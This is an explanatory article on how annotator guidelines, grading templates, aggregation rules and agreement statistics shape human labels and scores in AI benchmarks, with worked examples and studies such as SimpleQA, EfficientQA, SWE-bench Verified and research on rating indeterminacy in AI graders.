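# How Instructions and Grading Templates Shape Human Judgements in AI Benchmarks

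## From a model's answer to a benchmark score: what human annotators are given

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring how well a model performs them. Developers publish the scores to compare models and track progress between versions. A program can score some tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, by checking the model's answers against an answer key. Many other tasks need a person to decide whether a paragraph answers the question, whether one legal memo is better than another, or whether the question made sense in the first place. These people, whether crowd workers or experts, are usually called annotators, and each thing they judge is called an item.

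Annotators work from instructions, which may be one line or a long manual. The detailed parts of the instructions (definitions, rules for particular cases, worked examples) are called guidelines. Some benchmarks add a rubric, a list of criteria that often spells out what earns each score. The annotator then enters a judgement, or label, in a template, which consists of the question, the answer options, their order and the screen layout. Changing the instructions, rubric or template can change the labels, and through them the published score. The new labels may be more consistent with one another, closer to what the benchmark's makers set out to measure, or different without being better.

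### Grading, checking and validating

Annotators' most visible job is grading what models produce. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on office work from 44 occupations. Professionals in each occupation received a work request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, which they were asked to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per model per task.

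Annotators also check the test itself. SWE-bench is a benchmark that gives a model a software project and a written description of a fault, then runs hidden tests on the model's repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of its items. They rated from 0 to 3 how badly the description left out needed information and how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the item should be removed. GPT-4o, then a leading model, had solved 16% of the original items with the best publicly available set-up, and it solved 33.2% of the 500 items in the cleaned set. Some of that rise may come from a larger share of easy items, though OpenAI also found higher scores among items of equal difficulty. The developers changed the score by deciding which items belonged in the test, without grading any model's work.

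The annotators' remaining job is to provide labels for validating an AI grader, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. For each of 300 items in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, at least two annotators saw the question, the reference answer (the one the benchmark stores as right) and the model's answer, and marked the model's answer right or wrong. A third annotator settled disagreements. The AI grader matched the resulting labels 92.67% of the time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, chose its AI grader by comparing several candidates with the majority label of three annotators on 100 recorded runs. The rule those annotators followed on doubtful runs therefore influenced which AI grader scored the rest.

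A single benchmark can involve all of this work. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The annotators who wrote the questions also graded four model responses to each one, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and said whether the question had a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Finally, the researchers read 300 of the AI grader's decisions and disagreed with two.

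### One answer on its way to the score

In an invented item, the question is "When did the bridge open?", the reference answer is "May 1987", and the model's answer is "March 1987", which has the right year but the wrong month.

Suppose the instructions say only that an answer is correct if it agrees with the reference. One annotator may reason that the questioner wanted to know roughly how old the bridge is, and accept the answer. Another may reason that March is not May, and reject it. The item is an ambiguous case, meaning that a careful annotator could defend more than one label under the instructions given. Because ambiguity depends on the instructions, adding one sentence to them can remove it. Under SimpleQA's definitions, an answer that contradicts the reference in any way is incorrect, so "March 1987" is incorrect. A bare "1987" counts as "not attempted", since it leaves out part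 of the reference without contradicting it. Wei and colleagues also tried to keep such cases out of the test by requiring question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" where they might have written "when". This helped only partly. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, 41 answers were truly wrong, and seven of those were incomplete, for example giving a year where the question asked for month and year.

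The annotator then records a judgement on a template. If it offers only "correct" and "incorrect", the annotator has to choose one of them for the bridge answer (researchers call this forced choice, a template that accepts exactly one option per item). More options let annotators record doubt. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), which reports a contest between question-answering systems, annotators chose between "definitely correct", "possibly correct" and "definitely incorrect", and the middle option covered answers that would be right under some reading of the question. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) gave two graders the question, the reference answer, the response and the rubric, with "unsure" as the third option. Five of the responses were hard to grade because the model reported that it had found nothing relevant, then offered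 general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The AI grader accepted all five under the rubric, but the human check put them in dispute.

A two-option template stops recording doubt about unclear cases but does not resolve it. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, took the 711 responses that human annotators had labelled partially aligned and had AI graders label each one aligned or misaligned. It then subtracted the percentage each grader called misaligned from the percentage it called aligned. The results differed by more than 100 percentage points between graders given the same prompt.

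Suppose two of three annotators then mark the bridge answer correct on the two-option template, and the third marks it incorrect. Such disagreement is common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. EfficientQA included a question about who has the most Super Bowl rings, where "who" could mean a player, any person including coaches, or a team. All three annotators noticed the ambiguity, but they still gave three different judgements of the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers".

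Somebody must now turn several labels into one, and the rule for doing so (the aggregation rule) can settle the matter by itself:

| Aggregation rule | Result for two "correct" and one "incorrect" | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | correct | 1 |
| Mean | two thirds correct | 0.67 |
| Most severe label | incorrect | 0 |

All three rules are in use. EfficientQA used a form of majority rule in which an answer was "definitely correct" if two of three annotators said so, and otherwise "possibly correct" if two of three had chosen either of the favourable options. Under that rule the Steelers answer is possibly correct, although only one of the three annotators had picked that label. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) averaged the grades that annotators had given to search results and kept the fractions, so a text with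 one grade of 1 and one of 2 scored 1.5. It also tried using only the highest grade, and only the lowest. For SWE-bench, OpenAI kept the most severe of three ratings because, it reasoned, an annotator can easily overlook a fault. One developer's severe rating was therefore enough to remove an item, and 68.3% of the items were removed. OpenAI accepted that this would remove some sound items.

The published score is usually an average over items, sometimes with a further calculation in which some labels affect the score more than others. SimpleQA's headline figure is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. A model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and give only the year for the other 10. Its score is 40 if the guidelines class those ten answers as incorrect and 42.1 if they class them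 as not attempted, even though the number of correct answers is the same.

### How a rule can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, two models answer the same 100 questions, and every ambiguous answer gives the right year but the wrong month.

| | Clearly right | Ambiguous | Wrong | Strict score | Half-credit score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 15 | 15 | 70 | 77.5 | 85 |
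| Model B | 75 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 77.5 | 80 |

Model B leads by five points under a strict rule that requires the month to match, while model A leads by five under a lenient rule that requires only the year. The answers are the same in both columns. If the guidelines award a fraction *w* of a point for an ambiguous answer, model A scores 70 + 15*w* and model B scores 75 + 5*w*, so they tie when *w* is 0.5. More generally, a lenient rule reverses the order when the model with fewer clearly correct answers has enough extra ambiguous ones to more than make up the difference. Here model A has 5 fewer clearly correct answers and 10 more ambiguous ones. If the guidelines give no rule, each annotator applies their own, and the order can depend on who graded which answers.

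The right ranking depends on what people need the answers for, so readers can't determine it from the table. The month matters to a lawyer dating a contract but not to someone placing a film in its decade.

Substantive changes to a grading rule move scores by several points. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised SimpleQA and found that its AI grader had trouble with approximate numbers. They removed the prompt's requirement that numbers match to the last significant figure and added acceptable ranges to the numerical reference answers. A response of 8,333 United Nations volunteers, previously marked incorrect against a reference of 8,282, was then marked correct. On the same 1,073 questions, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compares programs that match answers on hard mathematics problems. Compared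 with the standard program, a lenient one that accepted fractions in either of two notations and did not insist on degree signs raised accuracy by 2.7 to 6.7 percentage points, while plain character matching lowered it by 5.3 to 8.6. Software applied the rules in both studies, so none of these differences came from human graders changing their minds.

It is less certain that the order of models changes too, and published results are more reassuring than the invented example. EfficientQA's ratings allow a direct test because they separate "definitely correct" answers from "possibly correct" ones. Counting both as correct, rather than only the first, raised all eight systems' scores by between 8 and 13 points but left their order unchanged. The competition's organisers also rescored the systems on unambiguous questions alone and reported unchanged overall rankings, although their figures show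 two systems less than a point apart trading places. Research on search engines has found similar stability. Voorhees and Tice, in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found that assessors had legitimate differences of opinion over whether a response answered a question, but comparisons between systems stayed stable. Parry and colleagues had new annotators rejudge a 2019 collection of search results using the original descriptions of each grade. The new labels overlapped little with the old ones (0.15 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap), but the two rankings of systems correlated at 0.897, although some individual systems dropped substantially.

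Rankings can reverse when systems have similar scores but give different kinds of answers. On EfficientQA, automatic matching against reference answers gave the small system UCLNLP-FB 33.4% and another small system, NAVER RDR, 32.1%. Human annotators accepted many more of NAVER RDR's answers that weren't on the reference list, and it led by 42.2% to 39.4% on "definitely correct" ratings. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares text matching with human grading for five models on two question sets. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, one model ranked last under matching, with 50.7%, but third under human grading, with 70.3%. The top two models also changed places. On TriviaQA, the order was the same under both methods. These cases show that a grading rule can reorder models, but they don't show how often a change in human guidance does, because replacing a matching program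 with people is a much bigger change than rewording a guideline.

Scores are more sensitive than rankings to how strictly correct answers are counted. One EfficientQA system scored 65.8% on the strict count and 78.1% on the lenient one, and a reader who saw the two figures in separate papers might well mistake the difference for progress.

### What agreement measures, and what it misses

Researchers commonly support their labels by reporting inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items with matching labels. Chance matches inflate this figure, since two annotators who mark nearly every answer as correct will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers.

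Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews, takes out the share one would expect from chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement. Pe is the proportion expected if two annotators assigned labels at random, each using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

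Suppose two annotators grade 100 answers:

| | Second: correct | Second: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: correct | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First: incorrect | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 + 5 answers, so Po is 0.85. The first marks 88% correct and the second 87%, so by chance both would mark 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 of the answers correct and 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016 incorrect. Pe is therefore about 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 using unrounded inputs. Kappa is low despite 85% agreement because, as the table shows, the annotators agree on only five of the 20 answers that at least one of them marked incorrect.

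EfficientQA's annotators had almost the same percentage agreement, 85.7%, on whether an answer was definitely correct, but their kappa was 0.71. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of only about 50%, which happens when both labels are about equally common. The labels were far less balanced in *MM-ToolSandBox*, which used one annotator's labels to check an AI grader for the user's side of each run. The two agreed on 77% of runs, but kappa was only 0.142 because the annotator had passed 90 runs out of 100. A grader that passed every run would have reached 90% agreement and a kappa of zero.

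Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more annotators, provided that every item has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing labels and, on a rating scale, can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

Agreement figures also depend on choices made after the annotators have finished. Pairs of EfficientQA annotators matched on 69.2% of ratings when the organisers kept all three options separate, 76.7% when they merged the two favourable options, and 85.7% when they counted only whether an answer was rated "definitely correct". The strict cut made the same judgements look more consistent, but that is not evidence that it was the better definition of a correct answer. Comparing an AI grader with a majority label has a similar effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human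 Annotation* (2026) holds the texts, coding manuals and AI labels fixed, and finds that models generally agree more closely with the majority of three people than with each person individually.

Some studies use their own measure of agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two graders' scores. By that measure, agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between experts and the AI grader. The measure doesn't correct for chance, and a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

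None of these statistics measures accuracy. In the example of model A, if the benchmark's makers wanted the month to count but forgot to say so, two annotators who both assumed that the year was enough would give identical labels to all 100 answers. Their percentage agreement would be 100% and their kappa would be 1, but both would mislabel the same 15 answers. The figures would be the same if the guidelines had taught them this mistaken rule. James notes that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material. Low agreement can itself be the finding when a project collects annotators' own views (descriptive annotation) instead of asking them to apply one written standard (prescriptive annotation).

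SimpleQA kept a question only if two annotators had independently reached the same answer. A check with a third annotator still found real faults in 2.8% of the sampled questions, such as a question about the distance between cities that did not specify driving or flying. Haas and colleagues later dropped 101 of 1,218 SimpleQA questions because they were clearly ambiguous or because sources pointed to more than one answer. That higher rate is not a fair estimate for the whole benchmark, because they had deliberately favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a faulty reference answer makes even a true response count as wrong.

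## Why instructions can change a judgement: the theories

Two annotators may disagree over whether "March 1987" is a correct answer because they hold different standards of correctness, or because one of them skimmed the question. They may also both think that either label is fair, and have picked different ones because the form accepted only one. Researchers have a separate theory for each possibility, and each theory suggests different changes to the instructions.

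### Whose standard the annotator applies

People often hold different but defensible beliefs about how to label a text. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that anyone building a dataset has to decide how to handle these differences. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that deals with computers and human language.) Their main example is hate speech, where no single objective truth is available, but they apply the argument to all annotation.

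Dataset builders who want to record how annotators' views differ can use descriptive annotation, in which each annotator gives a personal view and the dataset works like a very detailed survey. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but rated support for mass murder as very harmful everywhere. A researcher studying where opinion divides would need this kind of data, as would a company asking whether the public would accept what its model does.

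Under prescriptive annotation, the builders choose one standard, write it into the guidelines, and ask annotators to apply it whether or not they agree with it. A social media company needs this when it trains a program to enforce its content policy. Because the standard is written down, outsiders can also read and dispute it. SimpleQA's grading rule is prescriptive, so an annotator who thinks the right year is good enough must still mark "March 1987" incorrect.

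Röttger and colleagues do not rank one approach above the other, but they insist that disagreement means different things under each. Suppose ten annotators judge whether a reply to a customer is polite, and seven say yes. If the question was descriptive, the three dissenters are part of the finding, since some people evidently think the reply rude. However, the builders cannot easily tell a sincere minority view from a careless click, because they have no correct label to check it against. For the same reason, a statistic such as kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how good the labels are. If the question was prescriptive, the three dissenters are a problem to fix. The builders can retrain the annotators if they misapplied the guidelines, or rewrite the guidelines if they failed to settle the case. Agreement is then a useful, though noisy, measure of label quality.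 Majority voting can correct errors in prescriptive labels, but it discards minority opinions in descriptive ones.

Now suppose the instructions ask only "Is this reply polite?" and don't say whose standard applies. Some of the ten annotators will answer for themselves, and others will guess at the company's standard. The 70% who said yes then include both people who find the reply polite and people who think it meets the policy, and nobody can separate the two groups afterwards. Röttger and colleagues call this an "undesirable middle ground" and think most NLP datasets were in it. Their argument is strongest for disputed items. They note that collections of clearly hateful and clearly harmless posts can reach very high agreement with minimal guidelines, so an open question probably does little damage when nearly everyone's standard gives the same result.

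They also concede that neither approach works perfectly. Ideal prescriptive guidelines would settle every possible item, but real ones only approximate this. A whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines used by Facebook's moderators in 2021, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Where guidelines have gaps, annotators must use their own judgement. Explicit guidance does not remove implicit bias either. In earlier work on racial bias in hate speech labels, targeted prompts only reduced it. Long guidelines also take training and time to apply, and whoever chooses the standard may ignore the views of marginalised people.

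Descriptive annotation needs many annotators per item. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's opinions takes dozens or even hundreds, drawn from a population that the builders have defined. One toxicity study recruited 641 people but could cover only 15 texts. A benchmark with three annotators per item therefore can't measure opinion well.

The point about gaps in the guidelines matters most for benchmarks, because ambiguous cases arise in those gaps. A benchmark can be prescriptive on its easy items and unintentionally descriptive on its hard ones. In the same paper's small experiment on hate speech, annotators who were given a brief definition still applied their personal views. High average agreement across all items can therefore hide a group of items on which annotators each followed their own rule.

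### How people produce an answer

The distinction between personal views and written standards does not cover how people arrive at an answer, which survey researchers have studied for decades. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering an attitude question into four stages. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use these to reach a judgement, and fit the judgement to one of the available answers.

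An annotator grading the bridge answer similarly works out what "correct" is supposed to mean, compares the two dates, perhaps recalls how similar items were graded, decides how serious a wrong month is, and picks a button. A definition in the guidelines affects the first step, and the available buttons affect the last. An earlier item can affect the steps between by making strictness or leniency seem normal. On this account, changing a detail of the task may change an annotator's label even if their beliefs stay the same.

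In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) apply findings from survey research to annotation. They use the title phrase for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them. In surveys, the wording and order of questions and answer options can change the answers. One well-known question asks whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television, and another version asks whether it should "allow" them. Logically, a person who would not forbid the advertisements would allow them, so the two versions should give mirror-image results, but the choice of verb affects the answers. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts.

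Many respondents also save effort by settling for a good-enough answer without weighing every option, which survey researchers call satisficing. They may take the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever statement they are given, give a row of items the same rating, or say "don't know". Satisficing ranges from a hurried search of memory to no search at all. Kern and colleagues add that some respondents give answers they know to be wrong to shorten the survey.

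How far this carries over to benchmarks is uncertain. A survey respondent usually answers a question once, about their own life or opinions. An annotator judges somebody else's text, perhaps fifty times in a row and for pay, which gives more reason to hurry. But an annotator may also have had training and may be looking at a reference answer, both of which reduce the effect of the wording. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, think the parallel is close enough to act on, arguing that few AI researchers have training in data collection and that survey methodology could improve the data that developers use to train models and give them feedback.

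If the difference between opinions and facts does carry over, answers to "Is this reply helpful?" should be more sensitive to wording than answers to "Does this answer match the reference?" But even in a factual benchmark, ambiguous items can require a judgement that is closer to an opinion. Both annotators of the bridge item can see the two dates, but they still have to decide whether the right year is good enough. Wording should therefore matter most on the ambiguous items in such a benchmark.

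Satisficing can also raise percentage agreement even as annotators take less care, because tired annotators tend to converge on the first plausible option. Longer guidelines could have the same result if hurried annotators skip the extra rules that conscientious ones would apply.

Kern and colleagues leave open whether a label that changes with the form is a mistake. They reason that the form's influence is noise if each item has one true label. But if the labels collected under different forms are equally valid, changing the form changes what the labels measure. Survey theory predicts that labels will change with the form, but it offers no way to tell which interpretation fits a given benchmark.

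### When more than one label is reasonable

A careful annotator who fully understands the standard can still find that two labels fit. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues study what happens when the template gives annotators no way to record such doubt, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) and the paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that the grading criteria allow several valid readings, so a person or an AI grader may consider more than one rating correct.

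Guerdan and colleagues model what an annotator thinks separately from what the annotator records. The response set is all the options the annotator finds reasonable. In a forced-choice template with the options "yes" and "no", the response set can be {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}, but the annotator can record only one option. They call a task underspecified when, as here, there are more possible response sets than options. Adding a "maybe" option, and telling annotators always to choose it when both answers are reasonable, makes the task fully specified.

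Suppose that for a certain item 40% of annotators find only "yes" reasonable, 30% find only "no" reasonable, and 30% find both reasonable. The people in the last group have to pick something. Let *b* be the probability that one of them picks "yes". In the matrix form that Guerdan and colleagues use, the recorded shares are

$$
\begin{pmatrix} \text{recorded yes} \\ \text{recorded no} \end{pmatrix}
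=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & b \\ 0 & 1 & 1-b \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.3 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Each column of the matrix describes one group of annotators. Those who accept only one answer always record it, and a fraction *b* of those who accept both record "yes". The recorded "yes" share is therefore 0.4 + 0.3*b*.

| *b* | Recorded "yes" | Recorded "no" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
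| 0 | 40% | 60% | no |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 1/2 | 55% | 45% | yes |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | yes |

The majority answer changes at *b* = 1/3, where 0.4 + 0.3*b* equals 0.5. Annotators' opinions of the item are the same in every row, with 70% finding "yes" reasonable and 60% finding "no" reasonable (the figures add up to more than 100% because some find both reasonable). A remark in the guidelines such as "when in doubt, mark yes" could move the item from the top row to the bottom one.

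Someone who has only the recorded labels cannot work out *b*. Suppose 55% of annotators recorded "yes". The population above could produce that result if the undecided people toss a coin. So could a population with no undecided people, in which 55% firmly think "yes" and 45% firmly think "no". A a third possibility is that 25% accept only "yes", 15% accept only "no", and 60% accept both and toss a coin, since 25 + 30 = 55. Hiring more annotators would make the 55% estimate more precise without ruling out any of these explanations.

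Even knowing *b* would not be enough to describe the three groups. That takes two independent numbers, and the forced-choice data supply only one, because the "no" share is the remainder. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, if annotators make no errors, forced-choice labels determine the distribution of response sets only when the task is fully specified. Otherwise, infinitely many distributions fit the same labels.

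Researchers can solve this problem by asking some of the same people the question both ways. They can then estimate what Guerdan and colleagues call β, the probability that someone who recorded "no" also found "yes" reasonable. β differs from *b*, which concerns only the undecided. In the coin-tossing example, 45% of annotators recorded "no", and 15 of those 45 percentage points came from undecided people, so β is one third. Adding a third of the recorded "no" share to the recorded "yes" share gives 55 + 15 = 70%, the true share who find "yes" reasonable.

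The full model also has a term for inattention, since an annotator may overlook an option they would accept on reflection. This term can accommodate the shortcuts that survey researchers describe. The model also assumes that all annotators with the same response set for an item choose among its options with the same probabilities. That looks doubtful for people, since some graders are habitually strict, and Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators may violate the assumption.

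### What forced choice does to the selection of AI graders

The paper's practical concern is the validation of AI graders. Suppose human annotators and an AI grader both have the response sets in the example, but when undecided, the humans choose "yes" 20% of the time (*b* = 0.2) and the AI grader 80% of the time (*b* = 0.8). Overall, the humans record "yes" 46% of the time and the AI grader 64% of the time. Their majority labels differ, so a validation study would count the item against the AI grader even though its response sets match the humans'. A grader with quite different response sets could also match the human labels by chance.

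To find out how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. The tasks came from existing datasets with at least three human ratings per item, and covered properties such as the relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity of a text. To estimate β for the AI graders directly, the researchers gave each item to each model ten times in a forced-choice version and in a version that asked for every reasonable option. The estimates varied widely. On the task of judging the fluency of summaries, they ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the model.

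Because the human data contained only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They assumed a value of β for each task and repeated the analysis across the range of values they had found in the models. They then chose the best AI grader by each of several agreement measures and tested it on two jobs. The first was content filtering, in which the grader decides which outputs to suppress. They scored it on how often it decided as the human annotators would. The second was estimating how common a property is among a model's outputs, which they scored by the gap between the grader's estimate and the human one.

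At worst, graders chosen by agreement with forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than those chosen by comparing response sets. The earlier version of the paper found a similar worst case, 34%, with five models rating toxic comments. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same grader ranked first on Cohen's kappa and on the estimation job. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. This happened even with the human β set to zero, because the AI graders also had uncertainty that their forced-choice answers didn't show.

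Measures that reduce the human ratings to one majority label led to poor choices even when β was small. Comparing the whole spread of forced-choice answers worked better, and one measure of this kind nearly matched the response-set method until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. In the simulation, having only 100 items rated both ways was enough to estimate the correction and choose almost as well as with complete information.

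The design somewhat favours response sets, because both jobs define the right outcome by the share of annotators who find an option reasonable, the same quantity the response-set measure is built on. That definition makes sense for a toxicity filter, since a company may want to suppress anything that many people could reasonably call toxic. A benchmark that wants each annotator's single best judgement might define the outcome differently. Because the human response sets were simulated, the experiments show how much forced choice could damage the selection of graders, but not how much it does with real annotators. The models are also dated, though the argument about *b* does not depend on them.

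Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the task where possible and collecting response sets where it is not. A middle option helps specify the task only if annotators use it as intended. EfficientQA's annotators could choose "possibly correct" but still split three ways over the Steelers answer. Response sets also have a drawback, because annotators must consider every option, and satisficers avoid that effort.

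### Predictions that separate the accounts

All of these processes can operate in one benchmark, and even in one annotator, but they imply different results when somebody changes the task. The table shows what would seem to follow from each if it were the main cause of disagreement.

| Change to the task | Annotators hold different standards | Annotators take shortcuts and react to wording | Annotators find several labels reasonable |
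|---|---|---|---|
| Add detailed guidelines | Agreement rises on the cases covered | Gains depend on people reading them, and may fade as the text grows | Labels move mainly on items with two defensible answers |
| Reword or reorder, keeping the same standard | Little change | Labels shift, most of all on matters of opinion | Recorded choices may shift, but response sets do not |
| Let annotators mark several options | Firm opponents still disagree | Hurried annotators mark one option and move on | Many mark both, and much disagreement disappears |
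| Give more time per item | Little change | Effects of wording and order shrink | Little change |

A rise in agreement after new guidelines is weak evidence for any of these theories. In the 40/30/30 example, two randomly chosen annotators agree 50.5% of the time if the undecided toss a coin. Telling the undecided to mark "yes" raises agreement to 58%, while telling them to mark "no" raises it to 52% and makes "no" the majority label. Both instructions make the labels more consistent without changing what anyone thinks of the item.

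Rewording is a better test, provided the researcher collects response sets under both wordings. If a new wording changes only which of two acceptable labels people record, it has changed *b*. If it changes which labels they find acceptable, it has affected how they understood the question or what they considered, as survey theory would predict. Forced-choice labels could be the same in both cases.

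## Experiments that vary how much guidance annotators get

### A definition or a full set of guidelines

Röttger and colleagues used hate speech labelling to test their argument about personal views and written standards. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers deliberately chose hard posts, on which three annotators for an earlier dataset had split two to one. Half of the posts had ended up labelled hateful in that dataset and half not.

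| Group | Question | Further guidance | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion, whatever others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guidelines | The same criteria question | Detailed guidelines behind a link, and a request to be objective and set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |

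The short-definition group is there to rule out the possibility that people agree more whenever a question mentions "criteria", which may make it sound like a test with a right answer. This group got that question, along with a definition under which a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. They agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did. The two groups also showed no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed about, so Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance fall back on their personal views. A one-sentence definition leaves them plenty of room to do so, since they still have to decide what counts as abusive.

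The full guidelines raised actual agreement by 20 percentage points, and not merely by pushing nearly everyone towards one label. Chance agreement, calculated from the two agreement measures, was about 67% in the personal-view group and 71% in the guidelines group, a difference too small to explain the rise.

It is less clear which part of the guidance produced the gain. The personal-view and full-guidelines groups differed in both their question and their guidelines. The short-definition group had the same question as the full-guidelines group, but the researchers did not ask its annotators to be objective and disregard personal feelings. That request may account for some of the gain. A fourth group with the short definition and the same request would have shown how much.

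The experiment also had no outside standard for checking the labels, so the kappa of 0.78 is evidence that they were consistent, but not that they were correct. A benchmark meant to reflect what users find hateful could still have the wrong labels.

An earlier paper, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), also found that a definition does little for consistency. Two groups of internet users saw potentially hateful messages from the time of the European refugee crisis. They said whether each message was hate speech and whether a ban was justified, and rated how offensive it was. One group read a definition first. Their opinions moved part of the way towards it, but the reliability of the labels did not improve and was very low overall.

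### When detailed rules lower agreement

In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues (2025) found that detailed instructions lowered agreement between annotators. They had expected the opposite, partly because a meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul had found that instructions and more intensive training raised agreement in other language tasks. The study's dataset, AmbiSent, has 252 English sentences whose sentiment people can reasonably read in more than one way. Crowd workers wrote the sentences to fit nine types, such as sarcasm, rhetorical questions and reports of two people with opposing opinions. Another 106 crowd workers then labelled every sentence positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

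Half of these annotators, chosen at random, received minimal instructions modelled on those of popular sentiment datasets, with a brief description of the task and two examples, one positive and one mixed. The other half received a definition of sentiment, three examples of each label and a rule for each of the nine sentence types. Under one rule, a sentence that praised one thing and criticised another was "mixed" if the two sentiments were equally strong, but if one was clearly stronger, it decided the label. So "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude" was mixed, but the same sentence with "very rude" was negative.

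A week later, the annotators reread their instructions and labelled 72 of the sentences again.

| | Minimal instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Same label from the same person a week later | 80.2% | 76.8% |
| Correct labels, average annotator | 67% | 70% |
| Correct majority labels | 79% | 86% |
| Median length of first session | 41 minutes | 62 minutes |

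The group given detailed guidance took 50% longer, agreed less with each other, and was correct slightly more often. The difference in agreement (alpha) was statistically significant, but the difference in how consistent annotators were with themselves was just short of significance.

Sentences with two opposing sentiments explain much of this pattern. When the detailed rule called for "positive" or "negative" on such a sentence, over 90% of the minimal group chose "mixed". In the detailed group, about 50% chose "mixed" and about 40% chose the label the rule required. Two randomly chosen members of the minimal group would agree on such a sentence at least 81% of the time (0.9²), compared with about 41% for two members of the detailed group (0.5² + 0.4²). Yet the detailed group gave the intended label more often, about 40% of the time compared with under 10% for the minimal group.

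More generally, suppose that all annotators start with the same answer and a fraction *q* of them switch to a new one after reading the guidelines. The chance that two of them agree is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². It falls from 1 to 0.5 when half have switched, and returns to 1 only when everyone has. Guidelines that contradict a shared habit can therefore lower agreement even while getting more people to apply the intended standard. This probably also explains much of the contrast with the hate speech experiment. Röttger and colleagues had picked posts on which people already disagreed, so the guidelines had little shared habit to contradict.

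In AmbiSent, "correct" means only that a label matches the reference label. The reference labels came from each sentence's author and at least two of the three native speakers who checked it, and they match the standard in the detailed instructions. Äyräväinen and colleagues use them as a sign of whether annotators followed those instructions. A researcher who wanted "mixed" to cover any sentence with both praise and criticism would count the disputed labels from the group with minimal instructions as correct.

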